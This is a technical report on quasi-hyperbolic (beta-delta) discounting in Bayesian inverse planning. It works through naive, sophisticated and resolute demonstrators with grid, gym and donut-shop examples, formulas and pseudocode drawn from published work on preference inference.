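# Naive versus sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic demonstrators in Bayesian inverse planning

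## What are beta-delta discounting and Bayesian inverse planning?

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring what someone values from what they do. The observer starts with a model of how people turn desires into actions, then uses it to work out which desires would have made the observed actions likely. Beta-delta discounting, which economists also call quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is a mathematical description of people who give the present extra weight and therefore make plans they later abandon.

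Beta-delta discounting matters for inverse planning when the person being observed is present-biased. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that each choice reflects the smoker's values will conclude that the smoker prefers smoking, while one who allows for present bias may conclude the opposite. The second observer will also want to know whether the smoker foresees the next relapse, because two people with the same values and bias can act differently depending on this. Economists call a person who wrongly expects to follow through *naive*, and one who foresees giving in *sophisticated*.

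The agent whose actions the observer sees is the *demonstrator*, and a *demonstration* is one observed sequence of its states and actions.

### Planning on a small grid

Picture a corridor of four squares. From west to east they hold a donut shop, the demonstrator's starting point, nothing, and a vegetarian café. The demonstrator's position is the *state*, and its *actions* are steps west or east. A *reward* is the utility that a state or action yields in the period when it occurs, before any discounting: say 4 for the donuts and 6 for the café. One step west reaches the donuts at once. The café takes two steps, so its reward arrives one period later. A turnstile just east of the start stops anyone from turning back, and lunch ends on arrival at either shop. (The corridor is an invented example, and its numbers come from no published study.)

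A *policy* assigns to each state the probability of each action. For a demonstrator who does not discount and never slips, the policy here is to go east and keep going. Real behaviour is messier, and inverse-planning models commonly allow for that with *softmax* choice:

P(action | state) ∝ exp(α × value of the action)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted reward the demonstrator expects to follow. The inverse temperature α sets how closely behaviour tracks value. With two actions, the odds between them are exp(α × the difference in value). At α = 1, the demonstrator in the corridor goes east 88% of the time. At α = 0 it chooses each direction half the time, and at α = 3 it goes east 99.8% of the time. Under this softmax rule, mistakes that lose more value are rarer when α is positive.

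Some papers write β for the inverse temperature, but this report uses α for the inverse temperature and β for present bias.

### Running the plan backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) used mazes of 17 by 9 squares. Each step carried a small penalty until the agent reached its goal, so a good planner took the shortest path, and softmax noise accounted for detours. In the first experiment, 16 people watched an agent's path stop partway and rated which of three marked goals it was heading for, in 99 such displays. Baker and colleagues computed the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule, and the results were close to the human ratings. The best-fitting version of the model let the agent change its goal along the way.

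Rewards can take the place of goals. If the observer is also unsure which planning model the demonstrator follows (its *type*), the rule becomes:

P(reward, type | actions) ∝ P(actions | reward, type) × P(reward, type)

The left-hand side is the *posterior*. The last factor is the prior, the observer's probabilities before seeing any actions. The factor before it is the likelihood, the product of the softmax probabilities of the observed actions. Evans and colleagues use a fuller version, in which the observer is also uncertain about the strength of discounting, the amount of noise and the demonstrator's beliefs about the world.

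The actions affect the answer only through the likelihood, which comes from the planning model. So the observer's assumptions about planning determine what the actions are evidence for. Suppose two observers of the corridor both know that the donuts are worth 4 and that α is 1, and both think the café is equally likely to be worth 6 or 2. They see the demonstrator step west. The first observer assumes no discounting. The second assumes that the demonstrator halves any reward that is not immediate, so that the café counts for 3 or 1 from the starting square.

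| Assumed planning model | Chance of stepping west if the café is worth 6 | Chance of stepping west if the café is worth 2 | Posterior probability that the café is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Delayed rewards halved | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

The first observer is now fairly sure that the demonstrator likes donuts better. The second has learned very little, since a person with that bias would probably have gone west either way.

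More data does not correct the first observer's error either, because random slips average out over many observations but a bias pushes the same way every time. If the demonstrator halves delayed rewards and values the café at 6, it will go west on about 73 lunches out of 100. The second observer, whose model matches the demonstrator, ends up favouring the true value by hundreds of billions to one, while the first ends up even more certain of the wrong value.

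Evans and colleagues criticize the usual practice of assuming optimal choice plus random noise. If a systematic bias repeatedly keeps someone from the option they prefer, an observer who models only noise will take each failure as evidence that they never preferred it. Baker and colleagues had a similar problem when inferring goals. In their simplest model, the agent has one fixed goal, so only noise can explain a wandering path. They also call the inverse problem ill-posed, meaning that behaviour alone does not determine a unique answer and the observer has to make strong assumptions.

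### Three discount functions

A discount function gives the weight that a person puts on a reward d periods away. Three forms matter here:

- Exponential: δ^d, with δ between 0 and 1.
- Hyperbolic: 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting.
- Beta-delta: 1 for a reward now and βδ^d for any later one, which gives the sequence 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on.

In beta-delta discounting, δ is the *long-run discount factor*, the constant discount between any two neighbouring future periods. The parameter β is the *present bias*, which applies once to everything that is not immediate. When β = 1, beta-delta discounting reduces to exponential discounting. The second observer's model in the corridor was beta-delta with β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

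The textbook chapter *Present bias* calculates the discount weights for β = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, and for an exponential discounter with the same δ. The hyperbola with k = 1 is added for comparison.

| Delay in periods | 0 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.75, δ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

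The three discounters differ in how fast the weight falls from one period to the next. The exponential discounter takes off 10% each time. The hyperbolic discounter takes off 50%, then 33%, then 25%, and the rate keeps falling. The beta-delta discounter takes off 32.5% for the first period of delay and 10% for each one after that. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, give the short-run discount rate as 1 − βδ and the long-run rate as 1 − δ. The beta-delta form therefore replaces the gradual decline in the hyperbolic discount rate with a single drop after the first period.

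### A preference reversal

A preference reversal occurs when someone prefers one of two future options in advance but switches to the other when the earlier one arrives, though the options themselves haven't changed. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between 100 now and 110 tomorrow, and the same choice delayed by 30 days. Under the hyperbola with k = 1, the 110 tomorrow is worth 55 today, so the person takes the 100. In the delayed choice, the 100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the 110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the 110. When the thirtieth day comes, they will take the 100 instead.

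Their example uses dollars, but the amounts are better read as quantities of reward. Ericson and Laibson stress that these theories describe how people discount pleasures and pains at particular times. A person who can borrow and lend may trade money now for money later at the market interest rate, however impatient they are for enjoyment.

Beta-delta discounting produces the same reversal. With the illustrative values β = 0.8 and δ = 0.99, 110 tomorrow is worth about 87 today, so the discounter prefers 100 now. When the 100 is thirty days away and the 110 is thirty-one, they are worth 59.2 and 64.4, so the discounter prefers the 110. In general, the preference between a smaller reward and a larger one a period later reverses this way whenever the ratio of the smaller to the larger is between βδ and δ. Here the ratio is 0.91, which is between 0.79 and 0.99.

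Hyperbolic and beta-delta discounters switch to preferring the smaller reward at different times. The hyperbolic discounter is indifferent between the two rewards when the smaller one is nine days away, and prefers the smaller one from then on. The beta-delta discounter prefers the larger reward until the day the smaller one is available. A result about when temptation begins under one form of discounting may therefore not hold under the other.

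Preferences over costs reverse as well. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin ask the reader to choose on February 1 between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They suppose that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most would be apt to put the work off until April 15.

### Why exponential discounting is the exception

An exponential discounter can be extremely impatient and still never reverse their preference as the rewards get closer. With a daily δ of 0.9, a reward of 110 tomorrow is worth 99 today, so the person chooses 100 today instead. They would also choose 100 in 30 days over 110 in 31 days, because the extra day reduces the later reward's value by the same 10% in both cases.

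The lecture notes of Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, contain a short proof. Let plans A and B differ only from period 1 onwards, and write u₁(A) for the reward that plan A brings in period 1, and so on. At period 0 the exponential discounter prefers A if

u₀ + δu₁(A) + δ²u₂(A) + … ≥ u₀ + δu₁(B) + δ²u₂(B) + …

Cancel u₀ from both sides and divide by δ:

u₁(A) + δu₂(A) + … ≥ u₁(B) + δu₂(B) + …

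This is the same comparison that the person makes on reaching period 1, so the plan does not change. Under beta-delta discounting, the same steps, this time dividing by βδ, lead to the same second line. But when period 1 becomes the present, the person instead compares u₁ with βδu₂. The factor β now reduces only the weight on u₂, whereas from period 0 it reduced the weights on both u₁ and u₂.

Conversely, plans hold only if the weight of one date relative to the next stays the same as both draw nearer. Each extra period of delay must therefore multiply the weight by the same number, δ, so the weights must be 1, δ, δ² and so on. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, proved this in continuous time and named it the "harmony case". He explained that 1957 and 1958 then have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956.

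The proof covers discounting by delay, not by calendar date. Strotz might give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because it is his birthday, and that weight would not change as the day approached. Ericson and Laibson add that if a person applies one fixed schedule of weights to calendar dates, their preferences stay consistent even when the schedule is not exponential.

### Where the ideas came from

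Strotz imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time but can reconsider the plan at any moment. Someone who does not notice the inconsistency keeps abandoning the plan and becomes a spendthrift. A person who notices it can restrict their own future options, which is now called *commitment*, or choose the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz himself took his salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, even though this meant giving up interest.

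Phelps and Pollak (1968) introduced the beta-delta weights in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* to model a generation's altruism toward later ones. Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied them to one person's choices over time and coined the name quasi-hyperbolic. He wanted to capture the main feature of hyperbolic discounting while keeping most of the mathematical convenience of exponential discounting. Following earlier work, he modeled the consumer as a sequence of *selves*, each choosing for one period and playing a game against the later ones.

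The discount function does not specify what the present self believes about later selves. Laibson assumed that the present self foresees its conflict with them, while the economist George Akerlof had assumed in 1991 that it does not. In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin credited both assumptions to Strotz and Pollak and compared their consequences for people with identical preferences. In their sense, a demonstrator with β below 1 is *naive* if it plans as if every later self had β equal to 1, and *sophisticated* if it correctly predicts that every later self will have the same β. A *consistent* demonstrator has β equal to 1, so it has no such conflict to foresee.

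Evans and colleagues brought this distinction into inverse planning, with a demonstrator who walks past donut shops on the way to a vegetarian café. They used the hyperbola 1/(1 + kd) rather than the beta-delta form, so beta-delta results need to be calculated separately. Naive and sophisticated demonstrators behave differently when a later self can change course, but they would behave identically in the four-square corridor, because the turnstile leaves no second choice for the demonstrator to predict.

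## How do naive and sophisticated demonstrators choose their actions?

Without the turnstile in the corridor, the demonstrator can turn back halfway to the café, so the value of its first step east depends on what it expects to do next.

O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that every type of person takes the action in each period that is best by their current preferences, given what they believe about their later behaviour. A plan with this property is a *perception-perfect strategy*. Sarver (2024) points out in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* that for a sophisticated person, such a strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the standard solution for games played in turns, with the person's successive selves as the players. A partially naive person expects their future β to be between its true value and 1.

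### A recursion with a delay in it

Evans and colleagues describe both types with one recursion. It keeps track of a delay d, the number of periods between the moment of planning and the moment the demonstrator is imagining:

EU(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

EU is expected utility, r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the demonstrator expects to take there. E is the average over possible values of s′ and a′. At delay d, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α × EU(s, a, d)), and its actual choices are those at d = 0.

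The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive demonstrator uses the choice rule at delay d + 1, and the sophisticated demonstrator uses it at delay 0. Suppose it is Monday and the demonstrator is thinking about Tuesday's lunch. The naive demonstrator assumes that on Tuesday it will still weigh the options as it does on Monday, when all of them are at least a day away. The sophisticated demonstrator knows that one of the options will be immediate by Tuesday.

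The sophisticated demonstrator uses delay 0 only to predict its later action. It values the consequences of that action at delay d + 1, because the Monday self is doing the planning. So it can dislike the prospect of eating the donuts even as it predicts that it will eat them.

Evans and colleagues wrote the recursion as a short program in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models. One function returns the demonstrator's choice probabilities and another returns expected utility, and each calls the other. Changing the delay in one call from d + 1 to 0 turns the naive demonstrator into a sophisticated one.

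### The beta-delta version

Replacing 1/(1 + kd) with a weight of 1 at d = 0 and βδ^d at every later delay converts the published hyperbolic recursion to beta-delta form. This version leaves out noise for now.

At any delay of 1 or more, the imagined reward and everything after it share the factor βδ^d. Taking that factor out leaves a sum discounted with δ alone:

EU(s, a, d) = βδ^d × (r(s, a) + δ·E[W(s′)])  for d ≥ 1

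W is the *long-run value* of a state. It is what the state is worth under δ, given the behaviour that the demonstrator expects from there on. At d = 0 the current reward has full weight and everything later has the factor βδ, so the value of a real choice is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + βδ·E[W(s′)]

Both types use this formula for Q, but they calculate W differently:

- For the naive demonstrator, W(s) is the highest value of r(s, a) + δ·E[W(s′)] over all actions. This is the optimal value for someone with no present bias.
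- For the sophisticated demonstrator, W(s) is r(s, a\*) + δ·E[W(s′)], where a\* is the action with the highest Q in that state. This is the value, under δ, of what it will really do.

In pseudocode, with the final state worth 0:

```
W_naive(s):
    if s is final: return 0
    return max over a of  r(s,a) + δ·E[W_naive(s')]

W_soph(s):
    if s is final: return 0
    a* = the action with the highest  r(s,a) + β·δ·E[W_soph(s')]
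    return r(s,a*) + δ·E[W_soph(s') after a*]

choose(s, W):                    # W is W_naive or W_soph
    for each action a:
        Q[a] = r(s,a) + β·δ·E[W(s')]
    pick a with probability proportional to exp(α·Q[a])
```

Both versions of W work backwards from the end. At every state, the sophisticated version needs the discount factor βδ to predict the choice and δ to evaluate it.

Hyperbolic discounting has no equally compact form. The ratio between successive weights changes with the delay, so no common factor can be factored out, and the recursion needs a separate value for each combination of state and delay. The naive demonstrator is also slightly different, because it imagines that its later selves will discount along the tail of the hyperbola, while the beta-delta demonstrator imagines that they will discount exponentially, as in O'Donoghue and Rabin's definition.

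Economists who estimate preferences from data use the same two-part structure. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) write a sophisticated person's current value as current utility plus βδ times a "perceived long run value", in which later utility is discounted by δ per period.

### β applies only once

A reward n periods away should have weight βδ^n. A single recursion with βδ at every step gives it weight (βδ)^n instead, which models an exponential discounter with a low discount factor, who is impatient but never changes their mind.

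*Beta-Delta (Quasi-Hyperbolic) Discounting*, a guide to the Python modelling library PyLCM, warns against using βδ to compute the continuation values. Its naive model computes them with δ and uses βδ only to simulate the choices. In the worked example, a person spreads 20 units of wealth over three periods, with logarithmic reward from consumption and no interest. With δ = 0.95, an exponential discounter consumes 7.01 and then 6.66, leaving the rest for the last period. A naive person with β = 0.7 consumes 8.71 and then 6.78. Using βδ for both steps would instead give 9.49 and 6.31. These last two figures and the sophisticated result below are additions to the published example.

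A sophisticated person with the same β and δ would consume the same amounts as the naive one. With logarithmic rewards, W is (1 + δ) × log(wealth) plus a constant for both types. The constant is lower for the sophisticated person, who expects to overspend, than for the naive person, who wrongly expects not to, but it doesn't affect how much either consumes today.

### The gym

The error does change behaviour in an example from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025). At home, the demonstrator can buy a gym membership, with a reward of −1, or choose "go home", which gives 0 and ends the episode. After buying, it can exercise, with a reward of −16, or go home for 0. Exercising automatically leads to a reward of 30 one period later.

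Skalse and Abate use the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + t), which gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 at t = 0, 1 and 2. At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the demonstrator has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it would rather go home.

The following calculation replaces their hyperbola with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and the preference still reverses. Begin with the choice at the gym, where Q(exercise) = −16 + 0.5 × 30 = −1 and Q(go home) = 0. Either type goes home if it gets this far. Now step back to the decision about buying:

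- The naive demonstrator expects to choose at the gym as if β were 1. Exercise is then worth −16 + 30 = 14, so W at the gym is 14 and Q(buy) = −1 + 0.5 × 14 = 6. It buys, and then it goes home.
- The sophisticated demonstrator predicts that it will go home from the gym, so W there is 0 and Q(buy) = −1. It never buys.

With these rewards and δ = 1, the two types behave differently only when β is between about 0.07 and 0.53. A demonstrator at the gym exercises if 30β is more than 16, so when β is above 0.53 both types buy a membership and exercise. A naive demonstrator buys if 14β is more than 1. When β is below 0.07, both types go home at once. In between, the naive demonstrator buys a membership it does not use, while the sophisticated one goes home.

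The faulty recursion applies a factor of 0.5 at every step, so buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5 from the start, and the demonstrator goes home at once. The sophisticated demonstrator does the same, but this one does so only because it is too impatient to want the exercise at all. A programmer who tested a "naive" model on this example alone might mistake this impatience for foresight.

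### A demonstrator that keeps to its first plan

Skalse and Abate also define a *resolute* policy. A resolute demonstrator chooses the plan that is best by its initial preferences and follows it regardless of what it later prefers. In the gym example, it buys and exercises.

| Demonstrator (β = 0.5, δ = 1) | Expects at the gym | Actions | Total undiscounted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | To exercise | Buys, goes home | −1 |
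| Sophisticated | To go home | Goes home at once | 0 |
| Resolute | To exercise | Buys, exercises, enjoys | 13 |

A resolute demonstrator is still present-biased, but it gives extra weight only to what is immediate when it makes its plan. If the membership cost 8, it would value buying and exercising at −8 + 7 = −1 at the start, and it would go home. A consistent demonstrator, with β = 1, would value the same plan at −8 + 14 = 6 and would buy.

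Its behaviour can also depend on when it started. Skalse and Abate give an example with a choice between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 3 one period later, using the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + t). A demonstrator that starts at this choice compares 2 with 1.5 and takes the 2. One that started two periods earlier compared 2/3 with 3/4 when it planned, so it waits for the 3. An observer who sees only the current state cannot predict which it will do. Naive and sophisticated demonstrators can follow *stationary* policies, which depend on the current state alone.

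Other researchers call the resolute solution a precommitment policy. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, remark that several reinforcement-learning papers on hyperbolic discounting mainly compute this kind of policy. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards.) Such an algorithm poorly predicts the actions of someone who cannot commit in advance, because that person will choose again at the gym.

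### What the demonstrator expects of its own noise

So far the demonstrators have always taken the action with the highest value. Under softmax choice they sometimes take lower-valued actions, and the modeller has to decide whether they account for these errors when they plan. Published models differ on this, and the modeller's decision can matter as much as the discounting.

Evans and colleagues put the softmax inside the recursion, so the imagined later selves also choose with some randomness. With beta-delta weights, the naive demonstrator's imagined self at delay d chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(αβδ^d × long-run value of the action). The imagined self's inverse temperature is therefore αβδ^d, while the demonstrator's actual inverse temperature is α. With α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the imagined self ten periods ahead has an inverse temperature of about 0.35,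 so its choices are close to random unless the actions differ greatly in long-run value. When the tenth period comes, the demonstrator still chooses with α = 2.

This naive demonstrator makes two mistakes about its later selves. It expects them to have no present bias, and it expects their choices to be noisier than they are. The second mistake is a by-product of how the recursion applies discounting. It remains when β = 1, so the "naive" and "sophisticated" versions of a demonstrator with no present bias still predict different amounts of noise if δ is below 1.

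The sophisticated demonstrator in the same recursion predicts its own noise correctly. Its W averages over all the actions it might take, weighted by their real softmax probabilities.

Skalse and Abate instead calculate the naive and sophisticated values assuming that later selves make no random errors, and apply the softmax only to the current choice. Their sophisticated demonstrator therefore anticipates its future bias but not the randomness in its future choices. The pseudocode above follows this convention.

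Abbring and colleagues treat the randomness as part of the person's preferences. Before each choice, the person sees a random addition to each option's utility and takes it into account. An outsider who cannot see these additions sees choices that follow softmax probabilities, but the person is not making mistakes. Having another choice later is therefore valuable in itself, because one of the options may turn out to be unusually attractive.

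The three conventions give very different predictions for the sophisticated demonstrator at the gym. The probabilities below were calculated for this report with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. In the last row, the random additions have a mean of zero and a spread set to match α.

| What the sophisticated demonstrator expects of later selves | Chance of buying, α = 1 | Chance of buying, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No noise (Skalse and Abate) | 0.27 | 0.05 |
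| Softmax slips (Evans and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Random additions to utility (Abbring and colleagues) | 0.76 | 0.13 |

At α = 1, a demonstrator that foresees its own slips prefers to buy the membership. It knows that it will probably go home from the gym, but that it will exercise by accident 27% of the time, which is worth 14 in long-run value each time. W at the gym is therefore about 3.8, and half of that is more than the fee of 1. Once α exceeds ln 6 (about 1.79), the demonstrator no longer prefers to buy, because slips are too rare to justify the membership fee.

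The naive demonstrator buys more than 99% of the time under either softmax convention. An observer who sees someone buy at α = 1 should therefore favour naive over sophisticated by about 3.7 to 1 if the model treats later selves as noise-free, but by only 1.4 to 1 if the demonstrator anticipates its own slips. Going home afterwards adds no evidence, since both types do so with probability 73%. No choice follows exercising, so the two types have no later choice to predict differently.

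### When a sophisticated policy exists

A naive demonstrator only has to solve an ordinary planning problem in each state. A sophisticated demonstrator needs a policy that is optimal in each state given that it will follow the same policy later, and it is less obvious that such a policy exists.

In an *episodic* problem, every possible policy reaches the end within some fixed number of steps. Skalse and Abate prove that each such problem has a resolute, a naive and a sophisticated policy, none of which needs to randomize (Theorems 2, 3 and 4). The naive and sophisticated policies can also be stationary.

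The proof for sophisticated policies uses backward induction on the length of the longest path from each state to the end. In states where that length is one, the demonstrator takes the action with the highest immediate reward. In states where it is two, the policy is already determined in every state that can follow, so each action has a definite Q-value and the demonstrator picks the action with the highest. The same step is repeated for longer paths until every state has an action.

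This assumes that the demonstrator never returns to a state. In a grid where it can walk in circles, the state has to include the number of moves left, so that a square with five moves left is a different state from the same square with four.

### Ties

Even when a sophisticated policy exists, it may not be unique. Skalse and Abate show this with their Crossroads example, which also works with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. The demonstrator can take a reward of 0.5 now or move on. If it moves on, it chooses between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 one period later. The later self values the delayed reward at 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it is indifferent between the two.

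The earlier self prefers the 2 to the 1, whereas the later self is indifferent. Both rewards are in the earlier self's future, so it values the 1 at 0.5 and the 2 at 1. If the later self would wait for the 2, moving on is better for the earlier self than taking 0.5 now. If the later self would take the 1, the earlier self is indifferent between moving on and stopping, so it may stop. Moving on and then waiting is therefore a sophisticated policy, and so is stopping at both choices, but they give different values of Q at the first choice. A half-and-half mixture of the two is not a sophisticated policy. The later self would wait half the time, so moving on would be worth 0.75, but the earlier self would still stop for 0.5 half the time. These are the beta-delta versions of the facts in Proposition 5.

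For a consistent demonstrator, it doesn't matter how ties are broken, because when its later self is indifferent between two options, its earlier self is too.

Some researchers add a rule for ties to get a single model of behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin assume that a person who is indifferent about doing a task now does it. Skalse and Abate have the demonstrator choose among tied actions with equal probability, and they show in Proposition 6 that this gives exactly one sophisticated Q for every episodic problem. In the model of Abbring and colleagues, random additions to utility make exact ties so unlikely that the choice probabilities are unique without a rule. Softmax slips inside the recursion also make the choice probabilities unique, because tied actions get equal probabilities.

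Exact ties may be rare in practice, but near-ties cause a related problem for inference. If the delayed reward in Crossroads rises from 1.99 to 2.01, the later self switches from taking the reward of 1 to waiting, and the sophisticated demonstrator's long-run value of moving on jumps from 1 to 2.01. The naive demonstrator's W is the larger of the two rewards, so it only moves from 1.99 to 2.01. When later selves are noise-free, then, a tiny change in a reward can sharply change the probability the sophisticated model assigns to an observed action. This could cause problems for an observer who searches over rewards with a method that needs smooth likelihoods. Putting the softmax inside the recursion smooths the jump.

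### Problems with no last period

Backward induction needs a last period to start from. Without one, hyperbolic discounting can't even give a finite value to a steady reward of 1 per period, because its weights (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) add up to infinity. With beta-delta discounting and δ below 1, the same reward has a finite value of 1 + βδ/(1 − δ).

The best reply can still go round in circles. Suppose that in each period the demonstrator either takes a treat worth 1 and faces the same choice next period, or gives up treats for good and receives 15 in the following period. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9. (The example is invented.)

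| Plan | Value now |
|---|---|
| Give up now | 6.75 |
| One treat, then give up | 7.08 |
| Two treats, then give up | 6.92 |
| Three treats, then give up | 6.78 |
| Four treats, then give up | 6.65 |
| Treats forever | 5.50 |

The demonstrator's best reply is to have one more treat if its later selves always give up, and to give up now if they never do. Neither always giving up nor never giving up is a best reply to itself, so any sophisticated policy that ignores history must be random. One such policy is to give up with probability 0.28 in each period.

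Skalse and Abate have a hyperbolic example with the same structure, called Tempt. They state that every sophisticated policy in it must be random, but their argument covers only policies that do the same thing on every visit. In the treat example, a demonstrator that keeps count can instead give up in every fourth period. With one, two or three periods to go, having a treat and waiting is worth more than 6.75. In the fourth period, waiting would mean four treats before the next chance and is worth only 6.65, so the demonstrator gives up. The cycle can start in any of four places, so there are four such sophisticated policies, which lead the demonstrator to give up in period 1, 2, 3 or 4 respectively.

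Other infinite-horizon problems have no solution of the usual kind, or infinitely many. *The Optimal Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems* (2017) studies choices about when to stop a process. With a finite horizon there is exactly one equilibrium, but the paper gives a two-state, infinite-horizon example that has none when the discount function falls quickly enough. The economists Krusell and Smith added beta-delta discounting to a standard model of economic growth and found a continuum of equilibria, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026).

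When there are several equilibria, a sophisticated demonstrator also needs a settled belief about which one it is in. Sarver describes how a person without one can put off a task forever, believing in every period that the next self will do it, even though each of those beliefs describes an equilibrium. O'Donoghue and Rabin rule this out by requiring that the person's prediction for any given date stay the same across periods.

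Adding noise to the model helps ensure that a solution exists. Abbring and colleagues prove that their infinite-horizon model always has a solution in which the state and the random additions to utility determine the person's choice. Cao and Wang reward each self for spreading its choices over several actions, which leads to softmax-like behaviour, and they prove that an equilibrium exists under fairly general conditions. As the reward shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the problem without the reward, though the selves may still choose randomly in it.

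Finding the equilibrium is a separate difficulty. The natural algorithm is to guess a policy, compute the best reply to it, and repeat. In the treat example without noise, this would alternate forever between always giving up and never giving up. Cao and Wang show that their version of the algorithm converges quickly when discounting is strong enough. They also construct a two-state example with weak discounting where the algorithm cycles between two policies, even though the equilibrium may be unique. An observer who relied on the algorithm in that example would never get a likelihood for the sophisticated type.

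Imposing a deadline makes the calculation straightforward again, but the deadline affects the answer. If the demonstrator in the treat example has its last chance to give up in period 20, backward induction implies that it would give up in periods 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4, so it stops in period 4, the first of these. If the last chance is in period 21, it stops in period 1. An observer who adds a distant deadline just to make the computation finish therefore unintentionally chooses which of the four sophisticated policies to expect.

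## How does each type respond to temptation in a gridworld?

Evans and colleagues compare the two types on a small street map with four places to eat. The outing has a time limit, so backward induction works.

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, has the fullest description of the map. StampyAI reproduces the textbook in a public collection of AI alignment texts. In the map below, S is the start and # is a blocked square.

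```
#   #   #   #   V   #
#   #   #   .   .   .
#   #   DN  .   #   .
#   #   #   .   #   .
#   #   #   .   .   .
#   #   #   .   #   N
.   .   .   S   #   #
DS  #   #   .   #   #
```

V is a vegetarian café and N is a noodle shop. DS and DN (D1 and D2 in the original paper) are Donut South and Donut North, two branches of the same chain that sell identical donuts. The demonstrator moves one square per period, cannot step back to the square it just left, and ends its outing at the first restaurant it enters.

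| Destination | Moves from the start |
|---|---|
| Donut South | 4 |
| Donut North | 5 |
| Noodle shop | 5 |
| Café, by the short route | 7 |
| Café, by the detour | 9 |

The short route runs past the door of Donut North. The detour turns east two squares before that door and reaches the café from the other side. The demonstrator has 11 periods, just enough for the detour's nine moves and a two-period meal. Turning east commits the demonstrator to passing up Donut North, because it cannot step back and no longer has time to go round to Donut North and eat there.

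### The naive path and the sophisticated path

An earlier chapter of the textbook uses the same map for a demonstrator that does not discount. A donut is worth 1, noodles 2 and the café meal 3, and each move subtracts 0.1. The café meal is worth 2.3 after seven moves, more than anything else on the map, so the demonstrator takes the short route there.

For the present-biased types, each meal gives an immediate reward when the demonstrator enters the restaurant, for how good the food tastes, and a delayed reward a period later, for how the demonstrator feels afterwards. Evans and colleagues split the meals this way so that the model can represent food that is especially tempting at close range.

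The naive demonstrator, Alice, walks four squares north towards the café and then turns into Donut North. Without noise, a consistent demonstrator would never do this. If it preferred donuts, it would go to Donut South, which is one move closer, and if it preferred the café, it would keep walking. Alice prefers the café at the start, when every restaurant is several moves away and her hyperbolic discount curve is fairly flat. The curve is steep when she is next to Donut North, so she prefers the donut there.

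Beth, the sophisticated demonstrator, has similar preferences but predicts that she would give in at Donut North, so she takes the detour and eats at the café. A consistent demonstrator would not take the detour, because the short route leads to the same meal two periods sooner.

The chapter that shows these paths gives no numbers for the rewards. It asks the reader to find a single set of rewards and a single k that produce both paths. The solution here was worked out for this reference. Let a donut give 10 on arrival and nothing afterwards, let the café give nothing on arrival and 24 a period later, and let k = 1. Noodles are worth nothing and walking is free. Each move adds one period of delay, which gives these discounted values:

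| Position | Nearest donut ahead | Café, short route | Café, detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 (South) | 2.67 | 2.18 |
| Turn-off for the detour | 2.50 (North) | 3.43 | 2.67 |
| Next to Donut North | 5.00 (North) | 4.80 | no longer available |

The naive demonstrator follows the short route until it is next to Donut North, then enters because it values the donut at 5.00 and continuing at 4.80. The sophisticated demonstrator knows that the short route ends in a donut, so at the turn-off it values that route at 2.50 and goes east, which it values at 2.67. At the start, it also prefers the detour (2.18) over Donut South (2.00).

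With the other numbers fixed, the naive demonstrator ends up at Donut North if the café's reward is between 18 and 25. The sophisticated demonstrator takes the detour only if the reward is between 22.5 and 25, so only this narrow range produces both paths. If the reward is between 18 and 22.5, the sophisticated demonstrator goes to Donut South.

When the café's reward is just below 22.5, the demonstrator does so because it predicts that it would not make the turn towards the café, so it never sets out on the detour. If the reward is 22.2, it slightly prefers the detour to Donut South at the start, by 2.02 to 2.00. But at the turn-off, three moves from Donut North, the hyperbolic temptation is already strong enough that it would prefer that donut to the detour, by 2.50 to 2.47.

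The two-part meals also allow the detour at lower values of k. If every meal gave its whole reward on arrival, no café reward would lead a sophisticated demonstrator to take the detour unless k was above 1. Delaying the café's reward by one period lowers that threshold to 0.5.

### A beta-delta version

The calculations in the rest of this section use beta-delta discounting and are original to this reference.

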